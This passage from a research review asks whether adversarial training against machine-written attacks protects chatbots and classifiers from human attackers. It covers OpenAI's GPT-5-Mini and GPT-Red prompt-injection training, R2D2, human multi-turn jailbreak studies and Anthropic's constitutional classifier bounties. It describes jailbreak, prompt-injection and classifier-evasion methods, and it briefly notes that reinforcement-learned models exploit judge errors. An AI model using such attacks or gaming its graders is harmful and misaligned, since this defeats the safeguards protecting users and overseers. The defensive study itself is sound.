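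ICE's synthetic attacks helped roughly as much as another 45,460 human-written examples. When Sinha and colleagues added the human attacks from round 2 to the baseline's training data, it scored 41.6% on round 2 and 38.4% on round 3. ICE had reached 43.4% and 39.9% using human attacks from round 1 alone. Adding ICE attacks based on both rounds to the human data raised accuracy on round 3 further, from 38.4% to 42.8%.

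The evidence that training on word swaps does harm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Training on TextFooler's word swaps cut accuracy by 20 points on round 1 and almost 5 on round 2, but accuracy rose slightly on round 3. The baseline had little robustness to lose on the later rounds. The TextFooler classifier also scored only 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI, two standard collections of non-adversarial examples, compared with 82% and 77% for the baseline. So the training had damaged the classifier's performance in general, not just against people. Keeping ordinary examples in the training data might have prevented this. The results are decent evidence that word swaps failed to help, but much weaker evidence that they make a classifier specifically vulnerable to people.

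Training on imitated attacks also lowered accuracy on ordinary text. BERT-Large scored 90% on SNLI before training on any attacks, 82% after training on round 1, and about 75% after further training on DI or ICE attacks. On MNLI, it fell from 86% to 77%, and then to 69% with DI or 66% with ICE. Like over-refusal, this would worry a chatbot developer because it gives users who aren't attacking a worse product.

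The second task was detecting hate speech, with human attacks that other researchers had collected over several rounds. Sinha and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful message above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. With synthetic attacks based on round 2, DI raised the AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.84, and ICE raised it to 0.83. On the later rounds, DI lowered the AUC by 0.01, while ICE raised it from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4. The standard errors on the ICE results are about 0.02, so its gains on the later rounds could easily be noise.

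Training on TextFooler and BERT-Attack examples did slightly improve the hate-speech classifier on round 2, to 0.78. People had made half of that dataset by minimally editing other messages, so the synthetic word swaps resembled the human attacks. The gain disappeared on later rounds.

### Why better-looking attacks didn't train better classifiers

Researchers often judge synthetic attacks by how often they succeed, how often their labels are correct, and how closely they resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these measures reliably picked out the useful training data, which developers would like to identify before paying for a human test.

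| Generator | Success rate against the baseline | Correct labels | Accuracy on round 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% |
| DI | 87% | 39% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 88% | 78% | 43.4% |

The success rates count only attacks with correct labels. Sinha and colleagues checked the labels by hand in 100 examples from each generator. TextFooler fooled the classifier most often but made the worst training data. Its labels were also more accurate than DI's, so mislabelling alone can't explain why training on TextFooler's attacks did harm while training on DI's helped.

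MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, TextFooler's attacks were closer than DI's to the human attacks in round 2, which makes sense because TextFooler changes a few words in a human attack. But slightly altered copies may teach the classifier little that it hadn't learned from the originals. The result also doesn't conflict with the distribution-shift bound, whose divergence term doesn't measure how alike the attacks look.

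All three measures gave the wrong result for the same comparison, TextFooler against DI, which involved a classifier that had also failed on ordinary text. None of them ranked DI above ICE. Sinha and colleagues also calculated correlations, but they had so few datasets that even a correlation of −0.98 between attack success and accuracy on round 1 was not statistically significant. These results don't show that correct labels or realism are unimportant. The safer conclusion is that a high attack success rate, the easiest of these numbers to obtain, is weak evidence that training on the attacks will help against people.

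### How many human attacks the generator needed

Sinha and colleagues also varied how many human attacks DI could learn from. They then trained the baseline on 10,000 of its synthetic attacks.

With 100 human examples, the resulting classifier was worse than the baseline in all three rounds. With 500, it scored 37.1%, 30.8% and 32.6% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, beating the baseline only on round 3. With 1,024, it scored 42.7%, 36.5% and 36.1%, which was slightly worse than the baseline on round 1 but better on both future rounds, 2 and 3. Increasing the number to 8,192 barely changed the scores on the future rounds, which were both 36.6%.

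About a thousand human attacks therefore seemed enough for the generator, but the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 examples from round 1. A team with only a thousand human attacks would start from a weaker classifier, and this experiment doesn't show how much those attacks would help in that case.

Accuracy was higher when DI learned from every round 1 example, at 48.2%, 39.1% and 40.1%. This last increase may have little to do with the extra human examples, because the paper elsewhere reports the same three figures for training on 850,000 synthetic attacks. Training on only 10,000 attacks from the same fully trained generator gave 41.8%, 32.3% and 36.3%. Training on 1.6 million gave slightly lower accuracy than 850,000 in every round.

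### Old attacks against new classifiers

The study's main weakness is that its test is static. Crowdworkers wrote the attacks in 2019 against other models, and nobody attacked the classifiers that Sinha and colleagues trained. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing against new human attacks to future work. Someone attacking the ICE classifier could have changed tactics, like the attackers who switched to family C in the three-family example.

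The direction of the error isn't obvious, because the test sets contain only statements that had already fooled a model. Most statements fail to do so. In round 2, only 8.1% of the statements that workers wrote were confirmed model errors. An accuracy of 43.4% on these test sets doesn't mean that a live attacker would succeed 56.6% of the time. Measuring that rate requires having people attack the new classifier and counting all of their attempts.

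### Letting people attack the trained model

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) had already done this for a different task, in which a model answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. An attacker succeeds by asking a question that the passage answers but the model gets wrong.

The study started with 87,599 ordinary human-written questions from SQuAD, a standard collection, and 30,000 from AdversarialQA, which people had written to beat earlier models. A program marked phrases in the SQuAD passages that could serve as answers, and a language model called BART wrote a question for each. BART had been trained on a sample of both human sets, so it partly imitated human attackers.

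Six question-answering models then checked each synthetic question. The program kept the question if at least five gave the intended answer. If fewer did but at least two agreed on an answer, that answer replaced the intended one. The program discarded the rest. This step addresses DI's problem with wrong labels, and it considerably improved the synthetic data in tests on stored attacks.

For the live test, Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of four models without telling them which. Each worker had to ask at least five questions and could ask up to 50. The pay was $0.20 per question, with a $0.50 bonus for every confirmed question that the model got wrong, and an expert checked all of those. The passages were new to the models. To stop a few busy workers from dominating the result, Bartolo and colleagues calculated an error rate for each worker and averaged the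 rates:

average error rate = (1/*n*) × Σ (confirmed model errors for worker *i* ÷ questions from worker *i*)

where *n* is the number of workers. The table also gives the plain share of all questions that fooled the model.

| Training data | Workers | Questions | Fooled, averaged over workers | Fooled, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 33 | 705 | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| The above plus human attacks | 40 | 798 | 17.6% | 15.5% |
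| The above plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 32 | 820 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| The above plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 30 | 769 | 12.3% | 9.2% |

Adding synthetic questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, from 17.6% to 8.8%. The raw counts were roughly 124 successes in 798 questions without them and 55 in 820 with them. Questions from the same worker aren't independent, and the published rates come without confidence intervals, but a difference this large is probably real. Adding another 1.5 million questions didn't help, since people fooled that model 12.3% of the time. It is less certain that the extra questions made the model worse, because only about 30 workers tested each model.

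The model trained on synthetic data was still easy to beat with repeated attempts. If each question independently had the average chance of success, a person asking ten questions would beat it at least once about 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the model trained without synthetic data.

The model improved much more against live attackers than on stored attacks. On the hardest part of AdversarialQA, the share of questions it failed to answer exactly fell only from 58.3% to 53.3%. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that static tests may underestimate improvements. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite with adaptive attacks. The difference probably arises because the stored set consists entirely of unusually hard questions, which can hide progress on the questions people mostly ask.

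It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the synthetic questions being adversarial. They also gave the model hundreds of thousands of extra training examples, and it got better at ordinary SQuAD questions too. The live test did not include a model trained on the same number of synthetic questions generated without adversarial influence. As a partial check using stored attacks, Bartolo and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of synthetic data from different versions of BART and scored them by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. On questions written to beat a BERT model, the trained model scored 32.3 when BART had learned only from ordinary questions and 44.1 when BART had also learned from human attacks. Training BART on human attacks seems to have helped, but the model trained directly on human-written data scored 65.3.

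### Stretching a supply of human attacks

In both studies, the generators that improved the classifiers had learned from human attacks, as had the classifiers themselves. The experiments therefore test how far a machine can stretch a limited supply of human attacks, and they don't show that machine attacks can replace human ones. The older *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) also relied on modelling people. It retrained a spam filter against a simulated human evader, which made the filter more robust to evasions that real people had written, although that part of the test used only ten spam messages.

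Imitating human attacks was attractive partly because the alternatives worked badly at the time. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports a failed attempt to fine-tune a language model as an attacker and suggests learning from human examples as one way forward.

A generator that imitates crowdworkers mainly prepares a model for attacks by crowdworkers. Sinha and colleagues expected their method to work on future rounds because every round's attacks came from the same process, with similar instructions and the same kind of interface. Bartolo and colleagues likewise tested their models against paid online workers, the kind of people who had written the attacks BART learned from. Neither study recruited experts with new approaches, and a generator that recombines old attacks would probably offer less protection against them.

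Neither experiment had people attack a model whose adversarial training came entirely from a machine that hadn't learned from human attackers, which would be closer to how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini. Sinha and colleagues compared generators that imitated human attackers with other generators, but only on old attacks. Bartolo and colleagues let people attack live, but every synthetic question came from a generator that had learned from human attackers.

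## Do chatbots trained against attacker models resist human red-teamers?

OpenAI has since run the live test missing from the classifier studies. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that they had prompted to find GPT-5-Mini's weaknesses but had not trained to imitate human attackers. They then paid people to attack both the original model and the trained one. People succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, a reduction of about two-thirds.

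The other evidence is less direct and mixed. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 has a perfect score against human attacks, but only in a test that replayed earlier attacks. In 2024, experienced red-teamers broke several defences that had held up well against automated attacks, but those defences had not been trained on machine-written attacks.

### Training tasks that a program can grade

The order of priority that GPT-5-Mini had to learn, from the system message down to text returned by tools, is called an instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues define the rule by the set of replies that the model may give. Let *B*₀ be every possible reply, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, counting from the highest priority. Then

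*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if the two sets have at least one reply in common

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer asks for one-sentence answers, and the user asks for the PIN. The first two instructions permit only single-sentence replies that don't contain the PIN. None of these satisfies the user, so the user's request has no effect. If the user had asked for a reply in French, the permitted replies would have narrowed to single French sentences without the PIN.

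The training tasks had to be easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Otherwise an attacker could win by making the task too hard, for example by asking the model to count thousands of words, and the model would learn to count rather than whose instructions to follow. A short program also had to be able to grade every reply, because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit a judge model's mistakes. The grading requirement excluded jailbreaks, since no simple program can decide whether a reply gives dangerous help.

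A language model wrote each task, along with a program to grade replies and sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks whose programs graded the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. Some tasks have one rule, such as a banned word, and others combine two to six. In a third group, the model must pick out one item from a message and report it in a strict format. The rest are harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message marks as not confidential.

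The attacker model that wrote and revised the conflicting messages had no safety training and was prompted to explore several strategies. Its attacks were much closer to purely machine-generated than those of the question-writing model that Bartolo and colleagues trained on human attacks. Human writing still had some influence, because any large language model is trained on a great deal of it, probably including some jailbreaks.

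### The live test with 127 people

The red-teamers were remote workers in the United States whose education ranged from a high-school diploma to a PhD. Each had ten assignments, and each assignment paired one version of the system with one of 19 types of task. The bounty for each pairing was $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. The only worker to beat a hard pairing would receive the whole bounty, which gave workers a reason to persist where others were failing and not to share attacks that worked.

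People attacked both versions of GPT-5-Mini alone, and also the trained version protected by an output monitor. The monitor was the same model, used to check each reply. If it found a violation of the hierarchy, the attack counted as a failure. The numbers of successes in the table were calculated by multiplying the published rates by the published task counts and rounding.

| System | Tasks | Successes | Success per task | Mean attempts per task | Success per attempt |
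|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 98 | 36.2% | 32.8 | 1.5% |
| Trained GPT-5-Mini | 265 | 31 | 11.7% | 52.4 | 0.4% |
| Trained GPT-5-Mini with monitor | 268 | 19 | 7.1% | 43.1 | 0.2% |

People did worse against the trained model even though they made about 60% more attempts per task. Guo and colleagues interpret the extra attempts as extra effort. Part of the increase may instead be because people had little reason to keep trying after they succeeded, and early successes were more common against the original model. Either way, the gap in success per task can't be due to people making fewer attempts against the trained model.

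The drop from 98 successes to 31 is far too large to be due to chance, but the monitor's effect is less certain. It seems to have cut successes from 31 to 19, and a difference of that size could be partly chance.

Ten assignments for each of the 127 workers would make 1,270, but the results cover only 804. If workers abandoned the tasks they found hardest, the published success rates are too high. That probably doesn't affect the comparison between the three systems much, because they had nearly equal numbers of tasks.

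The training clearly succeeded by the weakest standard of transfer, which is a lower human success rate than before. It's harder to say whether the model gained as much against people as against machines, because Guo and colleagues didn't give a machine attacker the same tasks with the same number of attempts before and after training. The nearest comparison is a stored set of machine-written prompt injections, on which the model's failure rate fell from 56% to zero. People still succeeded about a third as often as before, but they were attacking live and on different tasks from those in the stored set. Their 31 successes in 265 tasks would be far too many for the model to be safe to use if the PIN protected a bank account.

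### Performance on other tasks

The people in this test attacked the same kinds of tasks that GPT-5-Mini was trained on. This helps isolate the effect of replacing a machine attacker with a human one, but it doesn't show how well the model would resist human attacks on other kinds of tasks.

Guo and colleagues have some evidence on this from stored attacks. One set contains multi-turn conversations that OpenAI collected when people red-teamed its earlier models. A judge model grades the replies in this set because a simple program can't. Another set comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to get past each other's password defences.

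| Stored human attacks | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, system against user | 16% | 5% |
| Conversations, developer against user | 17% | 5% |
| Conversations, system against developer | 14% | 14% |
| Tensor Trust, system against user | 14% | 6% |
| Tensor Trust, developer against user | 24% | 9% |

Most of the reductions are close to the two-thirds seen in the live test, but the tests differ in almost every other respect, so the match means little. The training covered PINs, banned words and similar material, while the conversations cover general topics, so the model seems to have learned something about which instructions take priority that extends beyond its training exercises. It didn't improve when system and developer instructions conflict, which suggests that it didn't learn the whole hierarchy equally well.

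The training also reduced unsafe replies to dangerous requests, even though it had excluded such requests. When the system message contained a written safety policy, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. This was probably because the policy turned a harmful request into a conflict between the system message and the user, which the model had been trained to resolve. However, the requests resembled difficult ones from ordinary use, and people didn't revise them based on the model's replies.

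The model's chat quality fell slightly after training. On questions typical of ChatGPT, it had beaten o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons, and this fell to 66%. A score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions barely changed. On Tensor Trust tasks where the model should comply, it did so 90% of the time, compared with 91% before, so it was not resisting attacks by refusing everything. A developer might well accept these losses, although a five-point drop in preference would matter to a company that competes on how pleasant its chatbot is.

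### A stronger machine attacker

The attacker model used in training wasn't particularly strong, because it never learned from its successes. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a new attacker against the finished defender, which they kept fixed. They fine-tuned GPT-5 not to refuse, then rewarded it whenever the defender broke the hierarchy. The new attacker rarely succeeded at first, but it succeeded more often as training went on.

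The defender still had weaknesses that its training hadn't exposed. Perhaps the human red-teamers, who made about 52 attempts per task, didn't have enough time to find them. The output monitor slowed the new attacker's progress on all three groups of tasks. In tests with stored attacks, add-on protections like this had done little for the trained model and had sometimes made it worse. A developer relying on those tests might therefore have dropped a monitor that helps against attackers who adapt.

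### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The obvious next step was to keep training the attacker as well as the defender, which is what Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red. They started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and each round of self-play went as follows:

1. The training program chooses a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and one defender from a pool of models.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert something, usually the text that a tool returns, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal.
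3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that change something a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets no reward for these.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on from there.
6. Graders reward GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal. They reward the defender for resisting it and for finishing the user's task.
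7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the user's task discourages over-refusal. The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from rewriting the user's own instructions, which would let it win easily without training the defender to resist attacks from outsiders.

In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a kind of attack that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker made simple attempts to override the system message early in training and elaborate imitations of the defender's private reasoning later. A fixed attacker may never produce the elaborate attacks, so a defender trained against it could first face them in deployment.

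OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, the production model, on prompt injections written by GPT-Red, alongside many other tasks. It had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to training since GPT-5.2. No version of GPT-5.6 without this training is available for comparison, and earlier models differ from it in many other ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red as cleanly as the comparison between the two versions of GPT-5-Mini did.

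### GPT-5.6 against machines and against stored human attacks

Wallace and colleagues made some of the machine tests deliberately difficult. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area of work and all the data from one area, coding by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out groups, and 89% in the best one. Attacks in some groups may therefore have succeeded almost half the time, although grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

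GPT-5.6 did better on other tests. When GPT-Red attacked it live in the scenarios of the 2025 Gray Swan competition, fewer than 4% of attempts worked. Another test used stored attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning, generated by an attacker specialising in them. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. These gains are large, but GPT-Red both helped train GPT-5.6 and tested it, which leaves the same ambiguity that Tramèr and colleagues found with images. The held-out areas of work don't resolve this, because they test the model on unfamiliar tasks rather than against unfamiliar attackers.

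The stored human attacks from the same competition come from other attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted 100% of them after correction of one grading error, the best score in the evaluation. This result does not necessarily mean that human attackers are now easy to resist.

A replay supports that conclusion much less than a live test would. Claude Opus 4.5 had no training against GPT-Red, yet it resisted every attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL. Similarly, GPT-5.6 could resist many of the replayed attacks simply by being better than the models they were written for. There may also have been little left to fix, since human attacks had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1.

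Most importantly, nobody could revise the attacks against GPT-5.6, and revision can make a difference. The trained GPT-5-Mini resisted every attack in OpenAI's stored set of machine-written prompt injections, yet people who could revise their messages beat it on 31 tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different, but it shows that a model can resist every stored attack and still have many weaknesses.

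The replay rules out the possibility that GPT-5.6 learned only to recognise GPT-Red's stylistic habits. If it had, at least some of the human attacks should have worked, since they came from hundreds of people who had never seen GPT-Red. It's reasonable to expect GPT-5.6 to resist people better than GPT-5.1 did, but Wallace and colleagues report no live human test of GPT-5.6, so we don't know how much better.

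*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind also used adversarial training, fine-tuning Gemini on prompt injections and then evaluating Gemini 2.5 with attacks that adapt to the model. Adaptive attacks avoid the main weakness of replaying old ones, which don't adjust to the model being tested. But the work concentrates on automated red-teaming, and only tests with human attackers can show whether the resistance extends to them.

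### An early case of good resistance to old human jailbreaks

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained on GCG strings in 2024, had already resisted stored human attacks while remaining easy to beat. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a model of this size, too long to generate attacks from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually. At each of 500 training steps, they drew 8 attacks from the pool, ran GCG on them for 5 steps against the current model, and updated the model. Every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it from becoming too uniform.

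Each attack *x* comes with a target *t*, the compliant text that GCG tries to make the model produce. If *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to that text, the update reduces the sum of

−log(1 − *p*(*t* | *x*)) and −log *p*(refusal | *x*)

together with an ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The first term pushes the model away from complying and the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal. The third is there to preserve its usefulness. The result scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a similar model from the same base.

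Averaged over all requests, the human templates succeeded against R2D2 no more often than plain requests. This average combines two opposite effects, which appear when the requests are split by kind. "Standard" requests stand alone, "contextual" ones refer to a supplied document or other background, and copyright requests ask for protected text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

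| Kind of request | Zephyr, plain | Zephyr, human template | R2D2, plain | R2D2, human template | R2D2, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.4% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 57.5% |
| Contextual | 86.0% | 88.7% | 48.0% | 36.2% | 67.0% |
| Copyright | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |

On standard requests, the templates raised the success rate against R2D2 from 1% to about 5%, so the human-written part of the attack helped. On contextual requests, the templates seem to have lowered the success rate, possibly because an obvious jailbreak makes a harmful request easier to recognize. On both kinds of request, templates succeeded far less often than they had against Zephyr. A developer who looked only at the standard requests could report that training on machine-generated gibberish had cut the success rate of human jailbreaks by 94%.

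PAIR, by contrast, succeeded on 57.5% of standard requests against R2D2, not much below its 70% against Zephyr. Because PAIR revises its attacks after a refusal, as a live red-teamer would, it is probably a better guide than the templates to how R2D2 would have held up against a determined person in 2024. The templates show how it would have held up against someone who copied an old jailbreak from a website and tried nothing else after it failed.

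### When people broke defences that machines could not

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack several defences of that period live. They hired experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench in an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's internals. Each had up to 30 minutes per request. A second red-teamer started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o judged it a success.

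Li and colleagues compared human red-teamers with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked. People did better than the six attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, on the three defences where both kinds of attack were possible. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was a closed product, so its automated results come from its developers, who reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. People succeeded on 70.4% of requests against it.

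People often cite these numbers first when arguing against automated testing, and they do show that human attackers can have a very high success rate against a defence even when automated attacks have a low one. The automated results also ranked the defences in the wrong order. CYGNET looked more robust than RR, a related open defence, under automated attack, but people broke CYGNET more often.

Whether they count against adversarial training is another matter, because of which defences took part:

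- RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become harder to produce.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse even when it has already begun a harmful reply.
- LAT, or latent adversarial training, has an adversary disturb the model's internal activity during training while the model learns to behave correctly anyway.

Of the four defences, only LAT is a form of adversarial training, and its adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of writing prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately left out defences trained against a particular attack, which excluded R2D2. So none of the four was trained, as GPT-5-Mini was, against readable attacks from a model that kept revising them. The study is strong evidence that robustness *measured* with machine attacks may not hold against people, but much weaker evidence about robustness *learned* from machine attacks.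 LAT is the closest to a test of learned robustness, and people took longest to break it, at 17.3 minutes per successful attack compared with 12.6 for DERTA. But across the four defences, time per success didn't track how often people succeeded, so this may mean little.

The comparison also changed both the type of attacker and the number of messages allowed. The human attackers could hold a conversation, while all six automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. Of the humans' successful jailbreaks of HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn. If that share held for CYGNET alone, single-message jailbreaks would account for about 6 of the 70 percentage points. On that reading, most of the gap comes from the length of the conversation, not from any special human talent.

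That underestimates what people could do in one message, because nobody asked them to try. Someone who expects a conversation may open with a harmless question and never find out whether a single well-made message would have worked. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to test people limited to one message and machines allowed several, both against the same defences. Li and colleagues tested neither group but suggest both as future work. They also warn against treating the study as a like-for-like comparison, since the people had a time limit while the programs had a limit on steps.

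Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports the idea that some of the difference is due to the people. Red-teamers who weren't biologists spent a total of 240 hours using 43 questions to attack RMU, a method meant to make a model forget hazardous biological knowledge. They beat the combined automated attack by 25.6 points, and 14.3% of their successes took only one turn. This experiment adds only a little evidence because it confounds the same causes as the main one and has far fewer questions.

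Conversation length also matters for the newer models. GPT-5-Mini's attacker wrote only single messages, and GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5-Mini did improve on stored conversations with several turns, but the people who wrote them weren't responding to the trained model. A live test in which experienced red-teamers could talk to such a model for half an hour would therefore be considerably harder for the model than the one in which people succeeded on 11.7% of tasks.

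## Do safeguard classifiers trained on synthetic prompts survive human bug bounties?

GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.6 resist attacks because of how OpenAI trained the models themselves. A developer can also leave a model as it is and put safeguard classifiers around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained such classifiers mostly on text that language models wrote, and then paid people to attack them.

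Human attackers have beaten these classifiers, but with difficulty. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Nobody found one in the first bounty, but a team found one in a public demonstration in February 2025, and attackers found several more in later bounties. Attackers had put in about 1,700 hours against the version Anthropic described in January 2026 without finding one, though outside experts had broken the previous version.

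### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They had first tried the more usual approach of fine-tuning a chatbot on attacks that succeeded against it. In these preliminary experiments, the resistance didn't reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code, so they turned to separate classifiers.

A constitution, in their sense, is a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to forbid. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals, and allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new training data from it. The process goes like this:

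1. A language model with no training to refuse writes questions that cover each rule, both harmful and harmless.
2. The same model writes answers, and a second model removes any accidental refusals.
3. A program multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. An attacker model writes complete attacks, some of them long conversations. The developer keeps those that draw a truly harmful answer from the target.
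5. The classifiers train on all of this, together with harmless text from contractors.

Step 3 used known jailbreaking techniques, and the attacker model in step 4 worked from descriptions of such techniques, so a good deal of human knowledge about attacks went into the machine-written examples. Outside red-teamers had also tested earlier prototypes, and Sharma and colleagues adapted the classifiers as they noticed weaknesses. The bounties therefore can't show how well a classifier would do if its developer knew nothing about how people attack.

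Attacks from step 4 and an equal number of harmless questions about dangerous topics together made up less than 2% of the training examples. At first, many of the "successful" attacks drew answers that barely addressed the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that, for text classifiers, a high attack success rate poorly predicted how useful the attacks were as training data.

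Two classifiers guard the model. One reads the user's input and can block it before the model replies. The other reads only the reply and updates its verdict after every token, a word or part of a word, so that the user can watch the reply appear without waiting for a check at the end. Let *s*ₜ be its estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the full reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as *s*ₜ passes a threshold, so a harmful reply gets through whole only if its highest score stays below that threshold. Sharma and colleagues gradually shift the training towards this highest score, using

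*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) *s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

as the prediction, with *ω* rising from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later, the prediction matches the way the classifier works in use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers and challenged people to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). This estimate relies partly on self-reported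 hours, so it may be too high.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it answered. They knew the system's design, and for most of the programme they could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once. A real attacker without the expertise to check an answer would not have this feedback.

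People submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five. The best participant answered six across several reports combined.

One report did look universal at first, but an implementation error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a reply. It makes sense to set this report aside when judging what the classifiers had learned from synthetic data. However, the leak would matter as much as any other to someone deciding whether the product was safe.

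Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of Claude's own safety training. About 14% worked on Claude with no classifiers, 2% with the input classifier alone and 0.5% with both. Even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what the graders wanted. Participants could have asked more directly if they had been attacking Claude without classifiers, so the drop from 14% to 0.5% probably understates how much the classifiers protect.

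The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Blocking 44% of messages at random would have cut the attack success rate from 14% to only about 8%, so the classifier was clearly responding to what the messages contained. But a filter this broad might stop many attacks by blocking most discussion of science, without having learned to recognize disguised attacks.

### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

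The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they expect a novice to need reliable, detailed answers at many stages of making a weapon. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the novice has to complete *N* steps in a row. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Based on the best participant's results, they assume the novice gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing one step is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, and the chance of completing all of them is 0.77^*N*, compared with 0.95^*N* with an unguarded AI model.

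| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

The classifiers make success tens of thousands of times less likely on a 50-step task but only about two-thirds less likely on a five-step one, so the argument for ignoring partial jailbreaks depends on the task being long. It also assumes that each step fails independently, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could often recover from a bad answer by asking again.

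The bounty's results strengthen Willison's objection. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Attackers who shared their methods could therefore have collected passing answers to all ten, even though no single report contained them all.

### A cheaper version and an automated test

Sharma and colleagues next built a version that was practical to run. They based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote many more rules about harmless content, and improved detection with more training data and augmentation. This version covered only chemical weapons. They did not use attacks from the attacker model because the harmless questions paired with them were too similar to the forbidden ones and confused the classifiers.

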